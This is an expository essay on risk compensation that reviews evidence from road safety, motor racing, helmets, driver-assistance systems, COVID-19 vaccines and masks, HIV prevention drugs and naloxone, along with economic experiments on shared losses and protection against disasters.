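A seat belt helps only in a crash or a sudden stop, but a driver can notice better brakes on ordinary trips. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer under hard braking. They shortened stopping distances and helped drivers avoid obstacles in test-track experiments that Evans describes. A German researcher predicted from past crashes that fitting them to every car would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

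*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports a direct test of Wilde's claim that anti-lock brakes would bring no lasting benefit. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without these brakes, so neither cautious nor reckless drivers could choose them for themselves. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983.

Taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no overall difference in number. Evans notes that the additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented. The offset share was therefore about 1 for the number of crashes, but lower for total harm. The researchers also studied behaviour in 1985 and 1986 and identified six ways the drivers compensated. Some drivers paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated what the brakes could do in certain conditions.

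This is strong evidence that a safeguard can lose much of its benefit. But taxi drivers may respond more than most people because they can earn more by finishing trips sooner. The behavioural data also came from later years than the accident data, so the link between the two is indirect.

Some of the disappointing results may come from drivers misusing the brakes. The American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, summarised studies in which a rise in single-vehicle crashes almost cancelled the advantage of anti-lock brakes. Faster driving could explain this, but so could drivers lifting their foot when they feel the anti-lock pedal pulse. Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, TRL, found that drivers knew little about the system. Among men up to 55, those who had anti-lock brakes but knew least about them reported about as many accidents as men without them, while those who knew more reported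 fewer. This may be because careful drivers learn more about their cars, but if ignorance is the cause, training drivers would help more than weakening the brakes.

In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. Of these, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with anti-lock brakes. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy both. After allowing for this, the researchers found that neither device significantly affected accidents or injuries, and inferred that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

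The inference is weak because the study includes no measurements of speed. Airbags cannot prevent collisions, so we would expect an unchanged collision rate if drivers had not responded at all. The sample also contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Engineers expected airbags to prevent a fifth of injuries, but at most a third of the cars had them, so the expected reduction was about one injury in the whole sample.

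A Swedish study of studded tyres measured drivers' speed without their knowledge. On a curve, cars with studded tyres went faster than cars without them, but their extra grip still left them a larger margin against skidding. The higher speed therefore offset only part of the safety gain.

### Racing drivers

Researchers have studied motor racing because it lacks much of the variation that makes ordinary roads hard to study. In *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (Insurance Journal, 2007), the economist Russell Sobel explains that he could follow the same drivers on the same tracks in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, as their cars became safer.

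*Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) examined reckless driving in NASCAR. It covered races from 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Five drivers with long careers also had more accidents as their cars improved, so the trend was not just due to bolder newcomers.

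If injuries rise in proportion to reckless driving, the offset share is 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.1, or 0.18. Data from 662 races between 1994 and 2013 suggest a response of up to 3.8%, which would raise the share to 0.34. Most of the benefit remains in both cases. Sobel and Nesbit found no increase in injuries.

*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) treated one major NASCAR safety rule as a natural experiment and compared races before and after it. Accidents increased, as did the danger to spectators and pit crews. Yet according to a passage from the paper that Econlib quotes, serious injury had almost disappeared. A before-and-after comparison can also reflect other changes in the sport, such as new rules or a different points system.

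The only complete offset found in racing comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Estimates from racing therefore range from a modest loss of the safety benefit to a total loss. The common impression that racing drivers compensate heavily comes partly from counting crashes, which can rise even as drivers become much safer.

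Competition for position gives drivers a strong reason to compensate. Suppose that two equally fast drivers approach a corner and each can brake early or late. If only one brakes late, she takes a place from the other, gaining 5 points while the other loses 5. If both brake late, neither gains a place. Braking late also carries an expected loss from injury, which a new safeguard cuts from 6 points to 3.

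| Her choice | Rival brakes early | Rival brakes late |
|---|---|---|
| Brake early | 0 | −5 |
| Brake late, before the safeguard | −1 | −6 |
| Brake late, after the safeguard | 2 | −3 |

The safeguard changes each driver's best response from braking early to braking late, whatever the other driver does. Both therefore brake late, and each ends up with −3 instead of 0. The safeguard has created a social dilemma, and expected injuries have risen even though it halves a late-braking driver's chance of being hurt.

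Real races usually turn out less badly than this, because drivers already take many of the risks that could gain them a place. Organisers can penalise dangerous moves, but they may not want to remove them all. *The demand for aggressive behavior in american stock car racing* (2011) found that aggressive driving was a very important influence on the size of NASCAR's television audience. Ordinary motorists seldom gain anything by being one car ahead, so racing is a better guide to other contests than to commuting.

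### Bicycle helmets

In *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets lead cyclists to ride more dangerously, as opponents of compulsory helmets often argue. They judged that 18 studies did not support this claim, three were mixed and two supported it. Ten studies found that helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists.

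The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of the studies compared people who chose to wear helmets with people who did not, and cautious people are more likely to choose them. Among 22,814 Spanish cyclists in injury crashes, for example, those who had broken a traffic rule were less likely to be wearing a helmet. We can infer little from this about how the same cyclists would have ridden with a helmet.

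Both supporting studies came from the same British laboratory, and neither measured how helmets affect cycling. In one, the researcher rode with and without a helmet and found that drivers passed closer when he wore it. A reanalysis that sorted the passes by whether drivers left at least a metre found that the difference disappeared. In the other, people playing a computer game about inflating a balloon took more risks when wearing a helmet than when wearing a baseball cap.

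Only three of the 23 studies, all Norwegian field experiments, measured the same cyclists' behaviour with and without a helmet. In the first, 35 people rode 400 metres downhill, and those who normally wore a helmet went more slowly without it. The second, with 27 people, found a similar difference. In both, cyclists who did not normally wear helmets rode at the same speed either way. The third gave such cyclists time to get used to helmets and still found no drop in speed when they took them off.

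The researchers who ran the first two experiments thought their results supported risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues disagreed, because slowing down without a helmet does not prove that putting one on makes people speed up. They are right about people new to helmets, the group a law would affect. For habitual wearers, though, their rule seems too strict. These riders may go faster with a helmet than without one because they adapted to its protection long ago, but they may also feel uneasy without it.

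After New South Wales made helmets compulsory, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77%, and slightly more of them obeyed traffic rules than before. The reviewers left the report of these results out of their count because it had not been peer reviewed, but it measured the effect of compulsion, which most of the others could not.

### Driver-assistance systems

Adaptive cruise control takes over some of the decisions drivers would normally use to compensate for a safety measure, and it keeps working when they stop watching the road. Researchers therefore need to measure inattention separately from riskier driving.

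Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025), in *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, tested 29 drivers in a simulator. Each completed six drives of about eight minutes in lighter or heavier traffic, half of them while doing mental arithmetic. They could switch adaptive cruise control on and off whenever they wanted. They used it less in heavier traffic, but the arithmetic had no significant effect on their use of it. With the system on, they stayed more steadily in their lane and changed lanes no more often.

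These results show no sign of bolder lane changing. They provide little evidence about inattention caused by the system, because the experimenters imposed the arithmetic instead of letting drivers choose a distraction. Nobody could be hurt in the simulator, and the brake pedal did not work while cruise control was on, which may also have changed how people used it.

Earlier research that Halin and colleagues review does point to inattention. Driving automation makes drivers less aware of their surroundings, drowsier, more distracted and more likely to do other things. They also often misunderstand the system's limits, and exaggerated marketing makes this worse. A driver may therefore keep a safer gap than before and still react too late when the system cannot handle a situation, a danger that would not show up in average speed and distance.

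### Hedlund's four conditions

In 2000, the road-safety researcher James Hedlund proposed that risk compensation is more likely when people know the safeguard is there, feel its effect, have a motive to change their behaviour and are free to do so. The table applies these four conditions to the cases above and to two others that Evans discusses. The scores are judgments, since nobody measured the conditions directly.

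| Safeguard | Visible? | Effect felt? | Motive to change? | Free to change? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beams inside car doors | No | No | Some | Yes | Almost none |
| Seat-belt laws | Yes | Slightly | Some | Partly | Little or none in most studies |
| Helmets for new wearers | Yes | Slightly | Weak | Yes | No change in speed |
| Anti-lock brakes in taxis | Yes | Yes | Strong | Mostly | No fewer crashes, but less harm |
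| Safer NASCAR cars | Yes | Yes | Strong | Mostly | Offset share of about 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Adaptive cruise control: speed and gap | Yes | Yes | Some | Partly | Safer gaps |
| Adaptive cruise control: attention | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | More distraction |
| Blinking green traffic lights | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes | More crashes |

The blinking green light, which Israel used to warn drivers that amber was coming, meets all four conditions. A driver in a hurry could use the warning to get through before the light turned red. Crashes increased, but later film of drivers suggested that this was because the signal pressured them to decide quickly and gave them more chances to make a mistake, rather than because they were trying to beat the red light.

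The conditions separate most of the weak responses from the strong ones. A belt or helmet is easy to see but does not change how a car or bicycle handles, whereas drivers can feel when brakes are better and use them to save time. Adaptive cruise control has two rows because it limits a driver's freedom to follow too closely but not to look at a phone.

Hedlund's conditions are less useful for predicting the size of a response. Munich taxis and NASCAR cars have the same scores, but the taxis showed none of the expected reduction in crashes, while racing drivers kept most of their protection from injury. Knowing the result also makes it easier to score a motive as strong, so anyone using the conditions to predict a response should write down the scores beforehand.

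The scores can also change over time. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, the new danger was obvious, and Building Speed reports that car-insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks. Claims then returned to normal, and road deaths were back to normal within two years.

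## Checking the estimate against evidence from medicine and public health

Medical researchers can often assign safeguards at random, which road-safety researchers have rarely managed outside the Munich taxi study. The evidence is best for COVID-19, because researchers ran large experiments and followed hundreds of thousands of people through the pandemic. It is more mixed for drugs that prevent HIV infection. It is weakest for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, because much of the dispute over its effects depends on comparing American states that changed their laws at different times.

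### COVID-19 vaccines

*Does COVID-19 vaccination affect risk perception and adherence to preventive behaviors?* (Sorrentino and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies and pooled six of them, with 9,115 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, vaccinated people rated their risk at 70.3 on average and unvaccinated people at 70.8. Heterogeneity was low (I² = 17.5%), which means the studies' results varied little more than chance would produce. However, the 95% intervals run from about 61 to 80 in both groups, so vaccinated people could have felt ten points safer or less safe, on average, than unvaccinated people.

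The pooled figure also measures how much danger people perceived, not what they did. The two groups would score the same if vaccination had no effect on perceived risk, or if vaccinated people had felt safer, taken more risks and returned to their old level of perceived risk, as Wilde's theory predicts. The average therefore doesn't show whether people compensated.

The review describes behaviour but does not pool those results. Between 62% and 78% of vaccinated participants kept wearing masks consistently. In one study, handwashing fell by 15% and distancing by 22% after vaccination, while use of public transport rose by 18%. That study included only vaccinated people, who may have changed their behaviour because restrictions were easing for everyone.

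A British survey deals with this problem much better. Buckell, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK*, followed 161,309 adults under 65 from October 2020 to September 2021. They included only people who got vaccinated at some point, so they never compared people willing to be vaccinated with people who refused. Because people got their first dose on different dates, the researchers could separate the effect of the dose from the general return to social life.

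They found almost no response. A person's probability of having physical contact with a child from another household was rising at a rate of 4.8 percentage points per 100 days before vaccination and 4.7 points per 100 days in the two weeks afterwards. Physical contact with other adults jumped briefly around the day of the first dose, probably because the vaccination itself counted as contact. Visits to other homes, work outside the home and use of public transport showed no increase that the researchers could link to a person's own dose.

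Behaviour did change as more of the local population got vaccinated. The probability of working outside the home rose from 18% to 62%, and physical contact with people over 70 became more common once the most vulnerable had received a dose. Buckell and colleagues interpret this as population-level risk compensation. They adjusted for regional trends over time but acknowledge that people may have been following new official guidance instead of their own sense of the risk. The increase in work outside the home seems especially likely to reflect decisions by governments and employers. Healthy people who lived with someone vulnerable also changed their behaviour little when that person got vaccinated, which counts against the idea that they had mainly been waiting for others to be safe.

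### How much extra contact a vaccine can withstand

Ioannidis (2021), in *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation*, expected people to compensate more for vaccination than for safety measures in driving or sexual behaviour. They had cut their contacts drastically and found this a strain, so they might increase them a lot once vaccinated. He calculated how much exposure would have to rise to cancel a vaccine's benefit to the recipient.

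His model assumes that a vaccine with 80% efficacy makes 80% of vaccinated people immune, however often they are exposed to the virus, and does nothing for the rest. When infection is rare, the model gives the same break-even point as the offset formula. When infection is common, it takes more compensation to cancel the vaccine's benefit, because nobody's chance of infection can exceed 100%. The table applies his formula to both cases.

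| Vaccine efficacy | Exposure that cancels the benefit when infection is rare | Exposure that cancels it when 10% of unvaccinated people would catch the virus |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times the old level | 1.3 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 6.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | No amount |

The last cell follows from the assumption about immunity, which means that at most 5% of people given the 95% effective vaccine can catch the virus, however recklessly they behave, whereas 10% would have caught it without the vaccine. If heavy exposure can overcome a vaccine's protection, the true limits are lower. Ioannidis was most concerned about nursing homes, where a vaccine might work less well and staff might relax other precautions. He recommended keeping those precautions until there was better evidence.

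### Masks and distance

*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people in masks would stop keeping their distance, as critics had argued early in the pandemic. The study covered 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. In randomly chosen villages, the researchers handed out free masks, explained their value and reminded people in public places to wear them. Mask-wearing reached 42%, compared with 13% in the other villages. The share of people keeping their distance was also higher, at 29% compared with 24%. The researchers saw no increase in the number of people in public places, so crowding did not cancel this improvement.

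The trial tested the whole campaign, and the messages may have made people more careful than masks alone would have. Symptomatic infections supported by a blood test fell by about 9%. This result is less secure because *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* found that the two groups differed in size by more than chance would explain, and attributed this to staff who knew which villages were getting masks.

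Two street experiments isolated the effect of one person's mask on how close others come. In Berlin in April 2020, experimenters joined queues outside shops and tossed a coin to decide whether to wear a mask (Seres, Balleyer and colleagues, 2021, *Face masks increase compliance with physical distancing recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic*). The 300 customers who queued directly behind them stood an average of 162 cm away when the experimenter wore a mask and 153 cm away otherwise. In Paris the following year, experimenters asked more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*). The pedestrians came closer when the experimenter wore a mask, but only by 1 to 4 cm.

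Timing may explain the disagreement. Only about 17% of the Berlin customers wore masks themselves, so a mask was still unusual and may have reminded people of the virus. By the summer of 2021, masks were familiar. In Paris, the pedestrians who came closer were largely those who thought the mask lowered their risk, which is how risk compensation should work.

Aranguren and colleagues then estimated how the shorter distance affected the chance of infection. They deliberately assumed a weak mask that only halved the risk and a person who came 15 cm closer because of the mask. Even then, the mask reduced the chance of infection overall.

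Findings from other studies are just as mixed. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers. In ten of 13 laboratory experiments, people chose to stand closer to someone in a mask, whereas five of six field experiments found greater distances or no clear reduction. The field results deserve more weight because the people in those experiments could catch the virus. One laboratory experiment also measured how far apart people normally stood, and found that they stood farther than usual from unmasked people but kept their usual distance from masked ones. Standing closer to someone in a mask therefore need not mean that the mask made anyone careless.

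People could compensate for wearing masks by going out more, as well as by keeping less distance from others. Of ten studies of the introduction of mask rules, five found that people went out more, four found no change and one found that they went out less. Governments often changed other rules at the same time, but masks may well have made some people more willing to leave home.

### Drugs that prevent HIV infection

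Pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. It does not protect against other sexually transmitted infections. Condoms protect against HIV and these other infections, so someone who replaces them with PrEP may be safer from HIV but more likely to catch gonorrhoea.

The first large trials compared PrEP with a placebo, and neither group knew which pill it was taking. Because both groups in a blinded trial have the same reasons to be careful, the trial can give a good estimate of how well the drug works (*e* in the offset formula) but very little information about compensation (*g*). *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* points out that participants who did not know whether they had PrEP, or whether it worked, were unlikely to change their behaviour.

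*PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes two reviews that appear to conflict. One covered 18 studies of various groups and found no link between PrEP and riskier sex, but most of those studies were randomised trials in which participants might be taking a placebo. The other covered 16 open-label studies of men who have sex with men, in which everyone knew they had the drug. Most of these found more condomless sex or more sexually transmitted infections. In a French survey of men in this group, cited in *Challenges and opportunities for oral pre-exposure prophylaxis*, up to 27% said they might stop using condoms if PrEP became available, and 42% said they might use them less.

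The size of the response is harder to establish, since many open-label studies have no comparison group. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* followed 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic for two years. They used condoms less but had about as many partners as before, and many caught gonorrhoea or chlamydia. However, the clinic tested them every three months, and frequent testing finds infections that would otherwise go unnoticed. According to *HIV pre‐exposure prophylaxis for female sex workers*, condom use falls mainly among men who were already having condomless sex or taking other large risks. These men may lose little protection by using condoms less.

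Other groups have responded differently. Manguro, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Increased condom use among key populations using oral PrEP in Kenya*, found that condom use rose in a large PrEP programme. People who join such a programme also see health workers regularly, and their advice may have mattered more than the drug.

To measure the net effect on HIV infections, researchers need a trial in which people know they are protected. The English PROUD trial, published in 2016, randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men to start PrEP at once or a year later. Three men in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second. Some of the men on PrEP seemed to take more sexual risks, but other sexually transmitted infections were about as common in both groups. Because the men knew they were taking PrEP, the difference in HIV infections already includes the effect of any extra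 risks they took.

Lakdawalla, Sood and Goldman estimated in 2006 that treating people who already have HIV more than doubled their number of sexual partners and contributed to a large increase in new infections. Treatment extended patients' lives, but their partners may have borne part of the added risk.

Parents and officials have had similar worries about vaccination against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. Ioannidis lists the vaccine among the disputed cases but judges that compensation in sexual behaviour has generally been low. A large response would be surprising, because few teenagers avoid sex out of fear of a cancer that might appear decades later. The vaccine therefore gives them hardly any new motive, which is one of Hedlund's four conditions.

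### The dispute over naloxone

Naloxone can restart an overdose victim's breathing if somebody gives it quickly. By mid-2017, every American state had passed laws making it easier to obtain, for instance by letting pharmacists supply it without a prescription for each patient. Doleac and Mukherjee (2018), in *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations*, used the different dates of these laws to estimate their effect in cities. They found 15% more opioid-related emergency visits and 30% more opioid-related theft, with no change in deaths on average but a 14% increase in the Midwest.

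They gave two explanations. Users might take more opioids, or stronger ones, because an overdose had become less dangerous. People saved by naloxone might also keep using drugs, returning to hospitals and stealing. Only the first is risk compensation, but the estimates combine the two. Still, if deaths had not fallen, survivors alone could hardly account for a large rise in theft.

Critics objected that passing a law does not ensure that people have naloxone. Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, made this point in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018). Yet a programme in Baltimore went from giving out 42 kits a month to 769 after Maryland changed its rules, which shows that a law could increase distribution. Doleac and Mukherjee had no such figures for most places, so they relied on Google searches for naloxone,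 which rose by 7%.

The outcomes are hard to interpret too. An essay on the blog Notes On Liberty argued that more emergency visits could be good news, if people who would once have overdosed without medical help now get naloxone and go to hospital. Frank, Pollack and Humphreys, in *Does Naloxone Availability Increase Opioid Abuse?*, warned of poor measurement and of other influences on the results. *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021) notes that states were passing several opioid laws at about the same time, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one law. Doleac and Mukherjee controlled for many of these laws but could not easily control for the spread of fentanyl, a very potent opioid, through the illegal supply. This matters most for the Midwest, where they estimated an 84% rise in fentanyl deaths.

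*With a Little Help from My Friends* (Rees, Sabia and colleagues, 2019) was more hopeful, linking naloxone laws to 9–10% fewer opioid deaths in state-level data, although the effect seemed to come mainly from states that acted before 2011. An earlier version also found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Doleac and Mukherjee replied that their monthly data on cities and counties were more precise and covered more of the later laws. Their published paper, *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022), kept their main findings.

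Alexeev (2026) re-examined their results in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*. He reported that the dates of some laws were wrong, that nobody could verify the source of the Google data and that the statistical tests were invalid. After correcting these problems and adding another comparison group, he found no increase in emergency admissions for opioids. He told the harm-reduction magazine Filter that the result was "a very precise zero". His analysis removes much of the case for a large response, but hospital admissions cannot show how many deaths the laws prevented.

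Studies that follow individual users measure behaviour more directly. Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues (2021), in *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, reviewed seven studies of people given take-home naloxone. The five that measured heroin use found no increase. Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, followed 1,328 people who injected drugs and found that they injected no more often after the training. These studies could not detect people who started using opioids because naloxone was available, and people who accept training may be unusually careful. Among existing users, though, the offset share appears close to zero.

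In a contrary result, *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids rose after states passed naloxone laws and also after states restricted prescriptions. The study suggests that users had switched to illegal drugs. That explanation makes good sense for the restrictions but less for the naloxone laws, which did not make prescription opioids harder to get.

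### When exposure rises and harm falls

Exposure can rise while total harm falls, as in NASCAR. To test for this, researchers have to measure both separately, in people who know they have the protection.

PrEP is the best medical example. Open-label studies found riskier sex, but men given PrEP in the PROUD trial still caught far less HIV. The Paris mask experiment also fits, although Aranguren and colleagues calculated the fall in risk and did not observe infections. Most of the other cases do not fit the pattern, because there was hardly any extra exposure for the safeguard to outweigh. Bangladeshi villagers kept more distance from each other, and newly vaccinated Britons and naloxone users changed their behavior little.

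The answer may also depend on which harm a study measures. Suppose PrEP, a drug taken to prevent HIV, cuts the risk of infection per sexual act by 90%, and a man taking it then has twice as much condomless sex. His risk of HIV falls to 0.1 × 2, or 20% of what it was, but his risk of gonorrhoea from that sex doubles because PrEP does not prevent it. Measuring only gonorrhoea would make PrEP look harmful, while measuring only HIV would miss the increase in gonorrhoea, which regular testing and treatment might reduce.

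A sound study in which total harm rose would count against the pattern. The reported increase in Midwestern deaths from naloxone would have done so if it had held up with corrected data and a good comparison group. The estimate for HIV treatment is a more serious challenge because infections rose among people who did not receive the benefit, though one would have to weigh those infections against the deaths that treatment prevented. A weak vaccine could also increase total harm if people who trusted it tripled their contacts.

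### The cost of withholding protection

The World Health Organization did not recommend masks for the general public until June 2020. It cited a lack of community trials and concern about a false sense of security. *No evidence that mask-wearing in public places elicits risk compensation behavior*, a Dutch study, says that such concerns may have delayed protective measures elsewhere too. Caution about an untested measure was reasonable, but the delay harmed anyone who went without a mask that would have protected them.

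Withholding a safeguard gives up the whole expected gain to avoid losing part of it. If the gain and the loss concern the same harm to the same people, withholding the safeguard leads to more harm than introducing it whenever the offset share is below 1. An official who fears compensation therefore needs evidence of a very large response to justify withholding the safeguard, not just evidence that some people will become less careful. If naloxone prevented half of otherwise fatal overdoses, for example, such overdoses would have to double before deaths returned to their old level.

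This comparison also omits the benefits that people usually get from the extra exposure. People wanted vaccines partly so that they could see their families again. A man who stops using condoms because PrEP protects him gains something he values, even if he gives up some safety for it.

Withholding a safeguard is easier to defend when it is weak, people are very cautious without it, and others would be harmed if they took more risks. Even then, adding a second measure may be better than refusing the first, as with Ioannidis's advice to keep testing in nursing homes. Doleac and Mukherjee took a similar view of naloxone. They did not conclude that it was useless, and they found worse results where drug treatment was scarce, which is a reason to expand treatment.

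The Incidental Economist's *Should Doctors Use Naloxone Even If It Doesn’t Save Lives?* discusses what a doctor should do if wider access to naloxone had left total deaths unchanged. A doctor can save the life of an unconscious patient, and refusing would do almost nothing to make other users more careful. Any deterrent effect would require a public policy of letting people die, and people who overdosed before hearing of the policy would die without a chance to respond to it.

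## Working out who bears the risk that remains

Deciding whether to introduce a safeguard is simplest when the gains and losses fall on the same people, but often they do not. If a person's carelessness also harms others, a safeguard that protects only her may give her less reason to be careful while leaving them exposed. The remaining risk may then be larger than anyone planned, and it may fall on people who had no say. Insurance schemes and social safety nets are the clearest cases, because they work by spreading one person's loss over many.

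### The safety net game

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer (2013) studied this problem in an experiment in *Limited Liability, Moral Hazard, and Risk Taking*. In each round, a player receives 150 cents and may lose 100 of them. She can spend up to 50 cents on care, and each cent lowers the chance of the loss by two percentage points, so spending all 50 eliminates the risk.

If she bears the loss alone, each cent she spends on care saves her 2 cents in expected loss, so she should spend the full 50 and keep 100 cents for certain. In the safety net game, four players split every loss equally. Each cent spent on care still saves 2 cents, but only 0.5 cents of that goes to the player who spent it, so her best response is to spend nothing. If all four reason this way, all four losses occur and each player finishes with 50 cents. Sharing the losses turns a problem each player could solve alone into a social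 dilemma.

Füllbrunn and Neugebauer tested these predictions on 112 students in Magdeburg, who played for ten rounds. They added a public goods game with the same average payoffs but no element of chance, in which each cent spent on care reduced the group's shared loss by 2 cents.

| Care, in cents out of 50 | Player bears her own loss | Four players share losses | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
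| Prediction | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over ten rounds | 44.1 | 28.3 | 20.9 |
| First round | 43.1 | 34.7 | 26.2 |
| Tenth round | 44.6 | 20.8 | 12.4 |
| Choices with no care at all | 0.4% | 18% | 35% |

The students took far more care than selfish players would have, but sharing losses still made them much more common. The averages imply a 12% chance of loss for players on their own and 43% for players with a safety net. Expected income fell from about 94 cents to 78. In exchange, nobody had to bear a whole loss alone, and some people might think that protection worth the 16 cents.

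A player typically spent two or three cents more on care in the round after a loss of her own, and two or three cents less after all three of the others had losses. Füllbrunn and Neugebauer attribute the increase to a sense of responsibility towards the group, because they think self-interest cannot explain it. Self-interest could explain part of it, though, since players learned after each round how much care would have been enough. A player who had spent 20 cents when 30 would have prevented the loss could see that another 10 cents would have saved her own 25-cent share.

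The second reaction is more worrying, because players cannot tell from a loss what caused it. Three careful players can all be unlucky in the same round, and the fourth may conclude that the others have stopped trying. She then takes less care, which makes further losses more likely.

Care under the safety net fell by 40% in ten rounds. Something similar seems to have happened much more slowly among American savings institutions in the 1930s. In a 1992 study that Füllbrunn and Neugebauer cite, Grossman found that newly insured institutions took less risk than uninsured ones but took more after about five years, so an evaluation in the first year would have found no moral hazard.

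One remedy is a deductible, meaning that each player pays the first part of her own loss. If she pays a fraction *d* and the group splits the rest, a cent of care saves her

2*d* + 0.5(1 − *d*) cents.

This is more than 1 when *d* is above one third. With a deductible of 34 cents, full care would again be her best response, and the other three would still pay almost half of any loss. Fines for carelessness could have the same effect, but someone would first have to find out who had been careless.

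### What people learn from losses

In *Adversity is a school of wisdom*, Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2017) studied disasters that hit a whole group at once. In their experiment, 280 students played in groups of four. Without protection, there was a 50% chance in each round that everyone in the group would lose 20 tokens. Each player could pay 5 tokens to help protect the group. In one version, each payment cut the chance of the disaster by ten percentage points. In another, it cut the loss by 4 tokens. A third version replaced the gamble with a certain loss of 10 tokens, which each payment cut by 2.

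In all three versions, a payment saves each of the four players 2 tokens on average, leaving the payer 3 tokens worse off and the group 3 better off. Yet players cooperated 59% of the time when payments cut the chance of a disaster, 38% when they cut its size and 26% when the loss was certain. Standard theory implies instead that players who dislike risk should be keenest to reduce the size of the disaster.

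Köke and colleagues think players judged their choices in hindsight. When payments only reduce the size of the loss, a player always finds afterwards that keeping her money would have been better. When payments reduce the chance of a loss, her payment determines whether the disaster happens in one round out of ten. Paying leaves her 15 tokens better off in that round and 5 worse off in each of the other nine. If players favour each choice in proportion to how much it would have gained them, the average gain per round is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 tokens for cooperating and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for defecting, so they would end up cooperating a quarter of the time. In the other two versions, cooperation would die out. Actual cooperation was much higher, so this model helps to explain the difference between the versions but not the level of cooperation.

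Players' reactions to a disaster were mixed. These are the figures for the version in which payments cut the chance:

| Player's last choice | Pays next time after a disaster | Pays next time after no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Did not pay | 22% | 13% |
| Paid | 79% | 90% |

Disasters thus led some defectors to cooperate and some cooperators to defect. At these rates, a disaster raises cooperation when fewer than about 45% of players are cooperating and lowers it when more are. This is only a rough guide, because disasters were more common in groups where few people paid, and players also react to how few others pay.

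Suppose a safeguard quietly prevents half of the disasters, regardless of how many people pay. A payment then makes the difference in only one round out of twenty. In the hindsight model, cooperation scores 0.75 and defection 4.75, so long-run cooperation falls from 25% to 14%. The safeguard has removed half of a player's chances to discover that her own effort mattered. This may be harmless in a group that already cooperates well, since rounds without a disaster encourage people who pay to keep paying. But in a mostly careless group, it removes one of the few things that might have persuaded people to start paying.

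Reporting near misses may not solve this problem. In a fourth version, Köke and colleagues tried something similar by telling players after each round how many payments would have been enough to prevent the disaster. Cooperation was 54%, about the same as without the information. Players were more likely to pay after a round with too few payments and less likely to pay after a round with more than enough. Learning that a safeguard caught a serious failure may therefore make people more careful, but learning that there was more protection than needed may make them relax.

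### A private way out

In those games, a player could protect herself only by protecting everyone. Climate researchers distinguish two kinds of protection. *Mitigation*, such as cutting emissions, makes a disaster less likely for everybody, while *adaptation*, such as installing storm-proof windows, reduces the harm only to the person who pays for it.

People who can adapt have less reason to mitigate, as a game in *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation* (McEvoy, Haller and Blanco, 2022) illustrates. Each of four players has 10 tokens and will lose 20 unless the group acts. A token spent on mitigation cuts the chance of the loss by 2.5 percentage points for everyone, while a token spent on adaptation cuts only that player's loss, by 1.5 tokens. A token of mitigation is worth 0.025 × 20 = 0.5 tokens to a player who has not adapted. It is worth only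 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 to a player who has spent all 10 tokens on adaptation, because she can lose only 5. Her own benefit from mitigation is three quarters lower, but the other players still need it as much as before.

In the first round, players without the option of private adaptation put an average of 6.7 tokens into mitigation, and players with it put in 5.4. Players with the option also expected less from the rest of their group. They spent 2.8 tokens on adaptation, even though each of those tokens reduced their expected loss by only about 0.7 at the average level of mitigation. Perhaps they distrusted the others or disliked the risk. Letting players announce how much they meant to give brought first-round mitigation back up to 7.3 tokens, but the pledges weren't binding, and averaged over all ten rounds they brought no benefit.

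If players look after only themselves, each ends up 5 tokens in debt with private adaptation and 10 tokens in debt without it. Full mitigation would leave each at zero. Adaptation therefore reduces the loss when cooperation fails, but it also makes that failure more likely.

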